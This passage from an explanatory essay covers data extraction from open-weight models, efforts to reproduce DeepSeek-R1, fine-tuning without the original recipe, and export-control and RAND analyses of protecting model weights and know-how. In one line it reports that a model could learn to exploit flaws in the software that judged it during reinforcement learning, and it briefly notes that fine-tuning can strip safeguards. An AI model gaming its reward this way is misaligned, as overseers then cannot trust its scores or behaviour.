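Luo and colleagues tested it on real models with up to 65 billion weights whose data mixtures are public. They measured how much the estimated mixture overlapped with the real one, where 100% is a perfect match. With six broad categories, the overlap was about 94 to 95% for OLMo-1B and two LLaMA-1 models. It fell to 62–66% with 17 categories and to 30% with 87 programming languages, because similar languages are hard for a classifier to tell apart.

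The high scores are less impressive than they look, because most of the training data came from the web. For OLMo 2, the estimate overlapped with the real mixture by 89%. Web text made up 95.5% of that mixture, so guessing that it was all web text would have scored 95.5%. For OLMo 3, LLMSurgeon estimated the share of web text almost correctly (75.4%, against a real share of 76.9%), but it estimated 3.4% for books when the real share was 12.6%. It estimated 8.3% for Wikipedia, about 200 times the real share. The method is much less reliable for these smaller categories, which are what a copier who already expects mostly web text wants to know about.

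LLMSurgeon also assumes that the kinds of text a model writes reflect its first stage of training, so it would probably give a misleading answer for gpt-oss-20b, which wrote mostly mathematics and code when given no prompt.

### Getting fine-tuning examples from the model

Someone who has a base model and a fine-tuned version can also compare how they continue the same text. *Diff Mining* (2026) finds the tokens whose scores rose most during fine-tuning, which suggests what the fine-tuning was for. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) exaggerates the difference between the two models while the fine-tuned one writes. With this method, researchers recovered specific invented facts that the model had learned from fine-tuning on a narrow subject.

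The researchers also recovered a fictional character that nobody had meant to include. The AI model that wrote the fine-tuning texts had kept inventing the same character, and the fine-tuned model learned it. Accidents in a process rarely leave such a clear trace in the product, though the repair patch on the captured B-29 is another example. Training data would probably be harder to recover from a model fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of varied examples.

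Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, studied such a model, OLMo 2. Its developers have published its training data, including 939,000 examples used to fine-tune it to answer questions and follow instructions. Special markers in these examples show where the user's and the model's turns begin, and the model normally sees them only after its first stage of training. When the researchers gave OLMo 2 just the marker that opens a user's turn, it wrote a user's question and usually answered it too. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can prompt it this way, whereas companies that keep their weights private usually add the markers themselves.

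The researchers generated a million examples and looked for the closest match to each in the real data. Comparing the texts letter by letter suggested that the model had memorised almost nothing, but small differences easily distort this measure. For example, OLMo 2 generated a multiple-choice arithmetic question with the same problem, correct answer and explanation as a real example but different wrong answers. The letter-by-letter similarity was 0.70, below the usual threshold of 0.9. The researchers therefore used another AI model to compare the texts' meaning, which gave this pair a similarity of 0.99. They estimate that comparing letters misses at least nine-tenths of the data that can be extracted.

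They then filtered the extracted examples with Google's Gemini 2.5 and fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 base model on about 930,000 of them. They compared the result with a copy of the base model they had fine-tuned on the real data.

| Test | Real data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Varied reasoning (BBH) | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.74 | 0.78 |
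| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Reading (DROP) | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Following instructions (IFE) | 0.66 | 0.50 |

The model trained on extracted data also did about as well or better on two other tests of factual questions. It did much worse at following instructions, such as those about the format of an answer. Barbero and colleagues suspect that too few of the extracted examples involved following instructions. Some real examples had close matches among the million generated ones, while others had none. Real examples were more likely to have a close match if the training data contained other texts similar to them.

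This is a strong result, but it doesn't show how much the extracted examples had to resemble the real ones. Many of the tests mostly measure what the model had already learned in its first stage of training, and Gemini may have improved the examples by removing bad ones. The researchers did not fine-tune another copy on unrelated examples from a different model, for example 930,000 of them. If that copy had done as well, the similarity to OLMo 2's data would not have mattered much.

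Barbero and colleagues also extracted questions used in reinforcement learning. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained this way to solve mathematics problems, wrote out some of its training questions word for word. Reinforcement learning had made the model about a million times more likely to write some questions. The researchers had expected to extract few training questions, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for its answers and not for reproducing the questions. They don't know why the model reproduces them.

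They then trained a model themselves on 57,000 public questions, extracted the same number of questions from it, and trained the original base model on the extracted set. The two models scored similarly on four mathematics tests. As before, the researchers did not compare these results with those from unrelated questions.

### Original data and working substitutes

All the successful retraining experiments started with a base model that someone else had trained. SELECT found a substitute for 10,000 examples, and the OLMo 2 experiment found one for just under a million. Nobody has used these methods to recover enough text to train a large base model from scratch. A company that wanted to train one would have to collect the trillions of tokens itself, and could get at best a rough idea of the proportions from the weights.

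Recovering data from the later stages depends largely on what the developer has published. SELECT and WARP can't be used on gpt-oss, because OpenAI has not released its base model. DeepSeek has released the base model for its reasoning model R1, but nobody has shown that either method works on a model that large. Generating examples from the markers needs only the finished model, so it is the most likely of these methods to work on a large model with secret data. In one trial, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B produced what looked like fine-tuning examples, including a user's question about an error in a Python program. But when the data is secret, there is no published dataset to compare the examples with, so someone using this method could not tell which ones the model had memorised and which it had made up.

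A competitor may not mind if the recovered examples are made up, as long as they teach a model as well as real ones. Like the maker of a biosimilar, it wants a product that performs as well as the original, and it can test for that directly.

An author who wants to prove that a company used her book does need evidence of the original text, as does a researcher who suspects that a model scored well on an exam because the questions were in its training data. A Wikipedia passage that has the same effect on the weights as a news story is useless to them as evidence. Unlike the competitor, they already have the text they are looking for, so they can use tests like the one from Yin and colleagues. However, that test's score of 60.6% on the Wikipedia articles would be far too low to settle a dispute about a single document.

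A safety inspector might want to know only whether a certain kind of material was in the data. Luo and colleagues tested LLMSurgeon on this question by training small GPT-2 models on data that contained 5, 10 or 20% toxic text. Its estimates were 7.9, 12.0 and 22.7%, which ranked the models correctly but were each two to three points too high. Errors of that size would make it a poor way to check whether a developer had removed nearly all of some dangerous material, as OpenAI said it had tried to do for gpt-oss.

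A competitor with a working substitute dataset can also miss rare but important examples. Suppose a developer added 300 examples to its fine-tuning data to stop the model from giving a dangerous answer about mixing two medicines. In a set of 930,000, that is one example in 3,100, and a copier who generated new examples might produce few or none like them. A model trained on the substitute could then match the original on every test in the table and still give the dangerous answer. The copier would probably not notice without knowing to ask about those two medicines.

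## DeepSeek-R1: using the weights and rebuilding the recipe

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It also published a report on how it trained R1, but not the training data or the full training code. Many people used the weights without that information, while several groups tried to work out the rest of the recipe. These groups had more information than the researchers who examined gpt-oss, because DeepSeek had explained its method and released the base model.

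### What DeepSeek disclosed

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company describes two models that it trained from the same base model, which has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. It trained the first, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone. This raised the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high school students, from 15.6% to 71.0%. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages:

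1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable worked solutions.
2. It used reinforcement learning on problems with answers that software could check, with a small reward for keeping to one language.
3. It had the resulting model write many solutions and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model again on the whole set.
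4. It used reinforcement learning once more, this time also rewarding helpful and harmless answers.

DeepSeek also gave the formula for the reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, and software gives each answer a reward *r*, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then gets a score:

*A* = (*r* − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

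Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

The January report even described two methods that failed. One scored each step of a solution separately, and the other searched through possible solutions as Google's AlphaGo did with moves in the game of Go. The weights would not have revealed either attempt. But the report gave few of the settings that worked.

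DeepSeek supplied many of these in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the reviewers, told Science News that the company "basically showed its hand" (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*).

| | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models | Public | Public |
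| Training stages | Outline | Settings for each stage |
| Questions for reinforcement learning | Subjects | Number in each subject, samples |
| 800,000 fine-tuning examples | Approximate numbers | Statistics, samples |
| Cost of training from the base model | Private | $294,000 |
| Full training code | Private | Private |
| Base model's training text | Private | Private |

Some of the new settings mattered a lot. At step 8,200 of R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and the model's performance jumped. This probably partly explains why DeepSeek's later tables give R1-Zero 77.9% on AIME instead of 71.0%. In R1's last stage, DeepSeek rewarded general helpfulness only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because with more steps the model could learn to exploit flaws in the software that judged it. Someone working from the January report would have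 had to discover both by experiment.

The $294,000 covers 147,000 hours on NVIDIA H800 chips at $2 an hour. It leaves out trials on a smaller model and the roughly $6 million cost of the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek may have meant to publish more of its data. An appendix to the revised report describes the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data as available "to the public at xxx", which looks like an unfilled placeholder.

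### Running a copy

By September 2025, people had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, 10.9 million times. Every download is an exact copy, but having one doesn't mean being able to run it well.

The first obstacle is memory. At one byte per weight, R1 takes up 671 GB, and DeepSeek's instructions are for 16 H800 chips, which have 80 GB each. Speed is also limited, because the computer has to read all the weights it uses for a token before it can write the next one:

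tokens per second ≤ memory speed / size of the weights read per token

Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion weights and uses about 32 billion of them per token. At four bits each, those 32 billion take up 16 GB. An Apple Mac Studio with an M3 Ultra chip can read 819 GB a second, so it could write at most 51 tokens a second. The developer Awni Hannun ran the model on two of these computers, which took turns, and got about 15 tokens a second (Willison, 2025). R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on one set of competition mathematics, which would take almost ten minutes at that speed.

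A company with thousands of users can read the weights once and use them for many requests. This is hard with a model like R1, because different requests need different experts. The company has to spread the experts over many chips and keep the chips from waiting for one another. DeepSeek described its own system in early 2025. That May, the developers of SGLang, a free program for running models, came close to its speed using 96 chips. They got up to five times as much output as from a simpler arrangement of the same chips.

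A new architecture can make existing software unsuitable. Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and is a 1.56 TB download. Most language models keep a growing record of the text so far, so the software can easily go back to an earlier point and reuse the work. In 69 of K3's layers, the model instead keeps a summary that it overwrites as it reads, so the software must save copies of the summary to be able to go back. According to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), SGLang could run the model on the day of its release, but its developers had worked with Moonshot and NVIDIA to prepare. Moonshot also published some of its own software for running the model quickly, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports. People who download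 a model therefore often depend on its maker for some process knowledge about running it, even if they never want to train one.

### Changing a model without its recipe

Someone who wants to fine-tune a model needs its weights, some examples and suitable software, but not the original training data. Changing every weight takes much more memory than running the model, because the software must also store gradients and running averages. With a common optimiser, the total is about 16 bytes per weight, or 10.7 TB for R1, enough to fill 134 chips with 80 GB of memory each.

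A popular alternative, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

new table = *W* + *B* × *A*

*W* is one of the model's tables of weights. With 7,168 rows and 7,168 columns, it would contain 51 million numbers. *B* could have 7,168 rows and 16 columns, and *A* 16 rows and 7,168 columns. Their product has the same dimensions as *W*, but together they contain only 229,000 numbers, less than half a percent as many. Using these smaller tables restricts the changes that training can make, but they are often enough to teach a model a new style or task.

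The software can still be a serious obstacle. In March 2026 the start-up Workshop Labs published "Open Weights isn't Open Training", a post about fine-tuning Kimi K2 Thinking. The team found that Hugging Face's software would be awkward to use, so they added the model to another free program and checked the results against Moonshot's own service. On the forum Hacker News, addiefoote8, who worked on the project, explained that their first version processed 125 tokens a second on a machine with eight NVIDIA H200 chips, and their improved one processed 6,660. Processing 100 million tokens would take about nine days at the first speed and about four hours at the second. None of this work required Moonshot's training data, but someone who had only downloaded the weights could not have started fine-tuning right away.

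In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had fine-tuned to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Its staff had identified about 300 such subjects and collected 40,000 prompts in several languages. Tech Policy Press' *Open washing is everywhere in AI four criteria cut through it* argues, in a discussion of K3, that fine-tuning away refusals cannot restore history that was never in the training data. This is true if the new examples only teach the model to stop refusing. A company could also train the model on books that contain the missing history, but it would first have to find out what was missing without being able to check the original data. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards.

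Businesses use open-weight models heavily without having the recipes. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a report that the Republican chairs of two House committees published that November. The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American companies adopting Chinese models, and attributed the adoption to low prices, good performance and the ease of adapting the models. They consider this adoption a security risk, so they had a reason to emphasise how common it is, but Moonshot had already confirmed that Cursor used a Chinese model.

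Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot's statement that Composer 2, Cursor's coding model, was based on Kimi K2.5. Cursor had continued the first stage of training with more text and then used a lot of reinforcement learning, which changes a model much more than teaching it a new tone. Cursor had some help, since it used Kimi through another company's training platform under a commercial agreement, but Moonshot did not mention giving Cursor access to its data in the statement.

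### Distilling R1 into smaller models

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion weights, on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, so the whole set contained about 4.3 billion tokens, far fewer than the trillions used to train a base model.

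DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps, to see whether a smaller model could learn the same skills without a teacher. The table shows the percentage of problems that each model solved.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 57.2 |
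| Qwen 7B, distilled from R1 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 40.2 |

The distilled 32B model did much better than the one that learned to reason without R1's answers. Even the distilled 7B model beat it on AIME. Someone who has R1 can therefore pass on much of its ability to a smaller model without repeating the training that produced it. They could also do this without the weights, by paying DeepSeek to run R1 and saving the answers. But with the weights they can generate as many answers as their computers allow, and DeepSeek can't cut them off.

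DeepSeek warned that distillation might not be enough to surpass the best existing models, and that doing so may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Its early experiments support this. Reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion weights brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and DeepSeek saw large gains only when it moved to models with at least 32 billion. A competitor who had tried the method on one of the smaller models might have concluded that it didn't work.

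### Rebuilding the training process

Hugging Face started the Open-R1 project within days of R1's release. Its staff planned to reproduce the distilled models, then the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and finally the whole sequence of training stages. To replace the missing examples, they ran R1 on 512 NVIDIA H100 chips to generate two solutions to each of 400,000 mathematics problems. They kept the 220,000 problems with at least one correct solution.

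A Qwen model with 7 billion weights that they fine-tuned on these solutions scored 36.7% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size scored 43.3% in their tests. In May 2025 they released a second dataset of 350,000 solutions that also covered programming and science. The model they trained on it scored 52.7% on AIME, against 51.3% for DeepSeek's, but it was still behind on MATH-500, by 89.0% to 93.5%. (DeepSeek's model has different AIME scores because the competition has only 30 problems and the test settings changed.)

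With this release, Open-R1 completed the first of its three steps. The team had to find some of DeepSeek's settings by trial and error. For example, they doubled the learning rate from a common value of 0.00002 to 0.00004 and got clearly better results on programming problems. DeepSeek later disclosed that it had started at 0.00008 for its own 7B model.

Other groups worked on the reinforcement learning. Open-Reasoner-Zero, from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, started from the same Qwen 32B base model that DeepSeek had used in its comparison. It published its code and its questions, beginning with a set of 57,000. It reached 48.1% on AIME 2024, slightly more than DeepSeek's 47.0%, in about a tenth as many training steps. It used PPO, an older algorithm than DeepSeek's, with one parameter set to 1. In DeepSeek's own tests, described in its revised report, PPO did considerably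 worse with that parameter at its usual value of 0.95 than at 1.

The best evidence of what DeepSeek had left out comes from *DAPO* (2025), by Yu and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University. When they applied DeepSeek's published formula to the same Qwen model, the model scored only 30% on AIME. They suspected the report had omitted critical details. They raised the score to 50% by making several changes one after another.

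The biggest gain, from 42% to 50%, came from skipping questions that the model always or never got right, because the formula shows that it learns nothing from them. Yu and colleagues also gained two points by loosening a limit called clipping, which controls how far training can raise a token's probability before the formula stops rewarding the increase. The usual limit is a rise of 20%, so a token with a probability of 1% could go up to 1.2%. They raised the limit to 28%. In September, DeepSeek revealed that it had used a far looser limit in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, under which the same token could have risen to 11%. Both settings worked, though they were very different. DeepSeek had found the same problem as Yu and colleagues, and warned that a low limit could make the model worse.

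OpenThoughts, another open project, returned to distillation and ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose questions and teachers. Its researchers found that QwQ-32B, a smaller model from Alibaba, was a better teacher than R1 although it scored lower on some of their tests. Their 7B model, trained on 1.2 million examples, solved 53% of the AIME 2025 problems, about 15 percentage points more than DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size.

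| Project | From published weights | From DeepSeek's report | From new experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-R1 | R1's solutions, Qwen 7B | Fine-tuning on correct solutions | Problems, filters, learning rate |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen 32B | Reinforcement learning directly on a base model | Questions, a different algorithm |
| DAPO | Qwen 32B | The reward formula | Clipping, choice of questions, handling of long answers |
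| OpenThoughts | QwQ's solutions, Qwen 7B | Distillation of reasoning | Sources of questions, choice of teacher |

These projects matched or beat DeepSeek's smaller models, but none rebuilt R1 itself. A model with 32 billion weights, trained with reinforcement learning alone, scored about 50% on AIME, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. A medium-sized company could have afforded the computing for R1's later stages, but it would also have needed software that could train a model twenty times larger, and engineers who could keep it running.

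It is also unclear how much the projects owe to Qwen. Alibaba has not published Qwen's training data, which may have included many worked solutions to mathematics problems. If so, reinforcement learning may have partly brought out skills the model already had, and the same recipe could do much worse on another base model. DeepSeek tested for this by applying reinforcement learning to an older Qwen model, released before the first reasoning models. Its AIME score rose to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. The method therefore doesn't depend on copying another reasoning model, but ordinary worked solutions may still have helped.

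### OLMo and Puro-2B

Training a base model from scratch requires a recipe for the first stage too. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes one for its OLMo models, including the training text, code, settings and checkpoints.

The institute also explains why it made some of its choices. While developing OLMo 2, its researchers noticed sudden jumps in the model's error during training. They traced some of these to documents in which a short string of tokens repeated many times, so they filtered out text with 32 or more repetitions in a row. Someone who examined the finished weights would have no way of knowing about those documents, and might not even realise there had been a problem.

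But most researchers can't afford to follow a published recipe. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Puro-2B* that the computing needed to reproduce OLMoE, a small member of the OLMo family, would cost $200,000, and that reproducing Hugging Face's SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, would cost $719,000. Their group at Tsinghua University set out to match Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B for less than $5,090, a target they took from the name of NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card.

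They took the public architecture of another Qwen model, Qwen3-1.7B, and changed it slightly to get about 2 billion weights. They trained it from random weights, mostly on public datasets of web pages, code and mathematics. One version exceeded Qwen2-1.5B's average score on 15 tests after 14,262 card-hours, which cost about $4,400. Their best version trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, cost $6,900 and came close to the newer Qwen2.5-1.5B.

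Puro-2B is about a third larger than Qwen2-1.5B and came out two years later. The costs also assume a rental price of about 31 cents an hour per card and cover only the final training runs, not the experiments Luo and colleagues used to choose the data. An investment firm donated some of the computing. Still, the group never learned Alibaba's recipe, and it trained the cheaper version on 0.9 trillion tokens, compared with about 7 trillion for Qwen2-1.5B.

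Part of the saving came from the order of the data. In the second phase of training, the group kept the text that its sources rated highest for last, then averaged six late checkpoints. They estimate that reaching the same performance with randomly ordered text would have cost 2.4 times as much. After identical fine-tuning, the model trained on ordered text was still better at school mathematics than the one trained on randomly ordered text. Researchers can run such comparisons only if they control the first stage of training. If Alibaba had ordered the data for Qwen2-1.5B this way, nobody could have learned from the weights how much it had helped.

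### Are weights like a compiled program?

Programmers write software as source code, which a compiler turns into a file that a computer can run. People who have only the compiled file can use the program but will find it hard to understand or change. Users of open-source software also get the source code. Many companies call their open-weight models open source, but critics object that the weights are more like the compiled file.

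The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes this case in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* (2026). He compares releasing weights to handing over a cake without the recipe, so others can add icing but can't change the ingredients. A developer who thinks a model would be safer without text from Reddit can't remove that text and retrain the model. A regulator can't look through the data for instructions on biological weapons, and a scientist can't check how much of an answer the model has memorised. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, also points out that weights come without the training code and dataset.

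People on the other side reply that a compiled program is a poor comparison, because weights are easy to change. Someone who wants a slightly different model will nearly always start from the existing weights, even if they also have the training data. On this view, training a similar model from scratch doesn't modify the original, and a recipe that costs millions of dollars to run is of little use to most people. Some who hold this view still object to calling a model open source if its licence restricts how people can use it.

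I think the second side is mostly right about changing models. DeepSeek made its distilled versions of Qwen and Llama without their training data, and Cursor based a major product on Kimi K2.5. A programmer with only a compiled file could rarely do anything comparable. The objection about cost is also reasonable for large models, though Puro-2B shows it is weakening for small ones.

Marcus's argument about studying models is stronger. Fine-tuning can stop a model from repeating what it learned from Reddit, but it can't show what the model would have been like if it had never seen Reddit. Training data is also useful to people who never retrain anything. The Allen Institute has a tool that takes an answer from OLMo and, within seconds, finds matching passages in trillions of tokens of training text. But outsiders can learn more from weights alone than Marcus suggests, since researchers have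 shown that some Llama models memorised whole novels.

Outsiders can only partly check R1's test scores. DeepSeek says it removed text overlapping with test questions from its training data, including about six million mathematics documents, but acknowledges that reworded questions could have slipped through. Nobody else can search for them without the data. But anyone with the weights can give R1 questions written after its training. DeepSeek did this with AIME 2025, and R1 solved 75% of the problems, compared with 79.8% on AIME 2024. Memorised questions therefore can't explain most of its AIME 2024 score, although a few might account for some of the difference.

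## Whether to guard products or know-how: export controls and AI developers

Relations between Washington and Moscow improved for a time in the early 1970s. According to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* (1987), the United States and its allies approved the export of major car and semiconductor factories to the Soviet Union, and American companies sold it advanced machine tools and computers. The Pentagon then asked a task force under J. Fred Bucy, an executive vice president of the chipmaker Texas Instruments, to study how American technology reached Communist countries. The task force's report, *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (Defense Science Board, 1976), usually called the Bucy report, concluded that officials should shift much of their attention from most products to know-how. AI developers now face a similar choice between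 protecting their models' weights and protecting their training methods.

### Seventeen ways to pass on technology

Four panels studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices such as chips. Each panel rated how effectively 17 kinds of contact transferred technology in its field.

| Rating | Kinds of contact |
|---|---|
| High in all four fields | Turnkey factories, licences with extensive teaching, joint ventures, technical exchanges with ongoing contact |
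| Mostly in between | Engineering documents, consulting, processing equipment, commercial visits |
| Low in all four fields | Products sold without maintenance and operating data, licences without know-how, sales literature, trade exhibits |

The seller of a turnkey factory builds it, equips it and hands it over ready to run. The task force thought such deals worked because the two sides kept talking. The buyer asks for specific information, tries it, finds a new problem and asks again, often for several years. The buyer also needs competent engineers and suppliers, which the task force believed the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had.

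Someone who buys only the product can't ask its maker anything. The panels found that reverse engineering is "rarely an effective technique" for discovering current design and manufacturing technology. What a buyer can learn from the product may already be out of date. Even the operating and maintenance information that comes with a jet engine usually dates from the engine's development, and the maker may have better methods by the time the engine is on sale.

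The task force qualified this finding in two ways. First, a product still helps a rival by showing which approach worked, so the rival can stop spending money on the others. The Soviet bloc got this kind of help when it modelled its Ryad computers on IBM's. Second, a product can be useful in itself. An army can use a computer to help design weapons without knowing how to build the computer. The task force therefore wanted officials to judge a product by its "intrinsic utility", meaning what it enabled its owner to do, and to give less weight to the buyer's promises about how it would be used.

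It also recommended tight controls on "keystone" equipment. A factory that can buy all but one of the machines on a production line anywhere still can't make the product without the last one.

The evidence for all this was expert judgement. The task force admitted that its ranking was arbitrary, though it was impressed by how closely the four panels agreed, and its report describes no actual attempts at copying. All but one member of each of the airframe, jet engine and instrument panels worked for a company, and the chip panel included Gordon Moore of Intel. They knew their industries well, but their employers would also have benefited from one of the main recommendations, to approve most commercial product sales quickly. But the task force also recommended tight controls on selling know-how, which some companies in these industries were doing for large cash payments, so the members were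 not simply asking for whatever would make their companies the most money.

### Putting know-how into law

*Regulation of Critical Technologies under the Export Administration Act of 1979* (Overly, 1985) explains that Congress adopted the task force's approach in 1979. The new law defined technology as the information and know-how for designing, making or using goods, "but not the goods themselves". The regulations counted a conversation, a training course or a factory visit as an export if it passed technology to a foreigner.

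Deciding which know-how was critical was harder. Maurice Mountain, a Pentagon official who had served on Bucy's task force, described it as technology that the Soviets did not yet have and that the United States did not want them to get. This states the goal reasonably, but it doesn't help an official decide which licence applications to approve. Overly calls the regulation of critical technologies extremely controversial, and when he wrote, Congress was deadlocked over the national security provisions of a new bill.

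The government also kept controlling products. In 1987 the National Academies described a control list of commercial goods with 240 entries over 128 pages, including broad categories meant to cover new products not yet listed. Technical data had separate rules. Congress had amended the law many times, but nobody had completely overhauled the controls or the list since the system began, just before the Second World War. Civilian technology had overtaken military technology in many areas, so the controls affected a growing share of ordinary trade.

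The product list probably survived partly because products are easier to police. A customs officer can open a crate and compare the machine inside with a list, but cannot check what an engineer told a customer in private.

### What companies learn from their rivals

Surveys of American companies test the claim about reverse engineering better, because they cover far more industries and ask about rivals who were actually trying to learn from one another. The best known, *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987), collected answers from 650 research managers in 130 lines of business. The managers rated several ways of learning about a competitor's new technology from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

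| Way of learning | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Doing independent research | 4.76 | 5.00 |
| Licensing the technology | 4.58 | 4.62 |
| Reverse engineering the product | 4.07 | 4.83 |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.07 | 4.07 |
| Hiring the rival's researchers | 4.02 | 4.08 |
| Reading patents | 3.88 | 4.01 |
| Talking to the rival's employees | 3.64 | 3.64 |

Reverse engineering has by far the largest gap between the two columns. The difference of 0.76 is about ten times the standard error of either average and is very unlikely to be due to chance. As expected, taking a product apart reveals more about the product than about how to make it.

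But the managers rated reverse engineering much higher than Bucy's panels had. They ranked it second for products, and for processes it tied for third with publications and technical meetings. The difference may partly be due to who was doing the copying. An American pump maker who buys a competitor's pump already has a foundry, suppliers and staff who have made pumps for years, and can fill in much of what the pump doesn't show. The panels were also thinking of four especially difficult industries.

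Even for these companies, copying was expensive. Levin and colleagues asked what it would cost to duplicate a rival's innovation well enough to significantly affect the market. For a major product without a patent, the typical answer in 109 of 127 industries was either that copying would cost more than half of what the rival had spent on research and development or that nobody could do it in time. For a major process without a patent, the same was true in 112 industries. If competitors could learn nearly everything by examining a product, copying products should have been much cheaper than copying processes, but it was only slightly cheaper.

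Process knowledge also gets out in other ways. Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms in 1985 and found that rivals usually learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and generally knew the details of the product or process itself within about a year. Since a company doesn't sell its processes, competitors must often have heard about them from people, suppliers or documents. More recent patent evidence weakly supports the idea that product knowledge spreads faster than process knowledge. Davison found that other firms cited product patents sooner, but the difference was smaller and less certain when he tracked the patents' novel content instead of citations.

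Companies could respond by keeping their processes secret. In the survey by Levin and colleagues, secrecy scored 4.31 out of 7 as a way to protect new processes, but only 3.57 for new products. Levin and colleagues point out that companies want to advertise and sell a new product, and anyone can study it once it is sold.

A later survey, *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000), complicates this. In 1994, 1,478 American research laboratories estimated the percentage of their innovations that each kind of protection had worked for. Secrecy scored just over 50% for products and about the same for processes. It was clearly the best protection for processes, but for products, getting to market first worked about as well.

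Cohen and colleagues compared large firms in 33 industries covered by both the 1983 and 1994 surveys. Secrecy was among the top two ways to protect products in none of these industries in 1983, but in 24 of them in 1994. The researchers don't know why secrecy rose, and the two surveys used different scales. A company can keep a product secret until it goes on sale, and a head start of a year or two may be most of what it needs. If so, the secrecy the managers had in mind probably ended when customers got the product.

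### Two answers from RAND

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research institute RAND (2024), focuses on guarding the product. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them from leading AI companies, and gives two reasons for choosing the weights.

The first is that weights contain the results of everything the developer paid for, including data, computing and improved methods. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A competitor would need all the same ingredients to produce equivalent weights, while someone who stole the weights would need only the architecture, which might be inferred from them, and enough computing to run the model. RAND estimated the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for about 16 trillion tokens of output, roughly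 as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3.

The second reason is that weights are easier to guard than know-how. The weights of a leading model are a very large file, and few people need to copy all of it. Kimi K3, for example, is a 1.56 TB download. If a company let no more than 10 GB a day leave the servers holding a file of that size, a thief would need 156 days to get it out. A 20-kilobyte description of the architecture would take less than a second, and an engineer could simply remember it. Many more employees need to know the architecture than need to copy the weights, and much of the training data comes from public sources.

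Two years later, another RAND team addressed know-how in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). In the report, "algorithmic insights" are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These include architectures, ways of cleaning data and methods for the later stages of training, but not the weights or the data themselves.

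They argue that stolen weights give a thief one working model, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Research they cite found that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Over two years, that adds up to three halvings:

computing needed = 2^(−24/8) = 1/8

A company whose methods were two years behind would therefore need eight times as much computing to get the same result. Stealing the missing insights could in principle close that gap, but the company would gain less in practice because it would have learned some of them anyway from publications or its own research. It would also need chips, data and engineers to use what it stole.

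Insights are hard to guard because they are in many places. The same training method may exist as code on laptops, in a document, in slides and in the memories of the people who developed it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop with 20 experts, who worried most about people. An employee might talk too freely at a conference, for instance, or a foreign intelligence service might get someone hired.

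The team set out five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker.

| Level | Attacker, with rough budget | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
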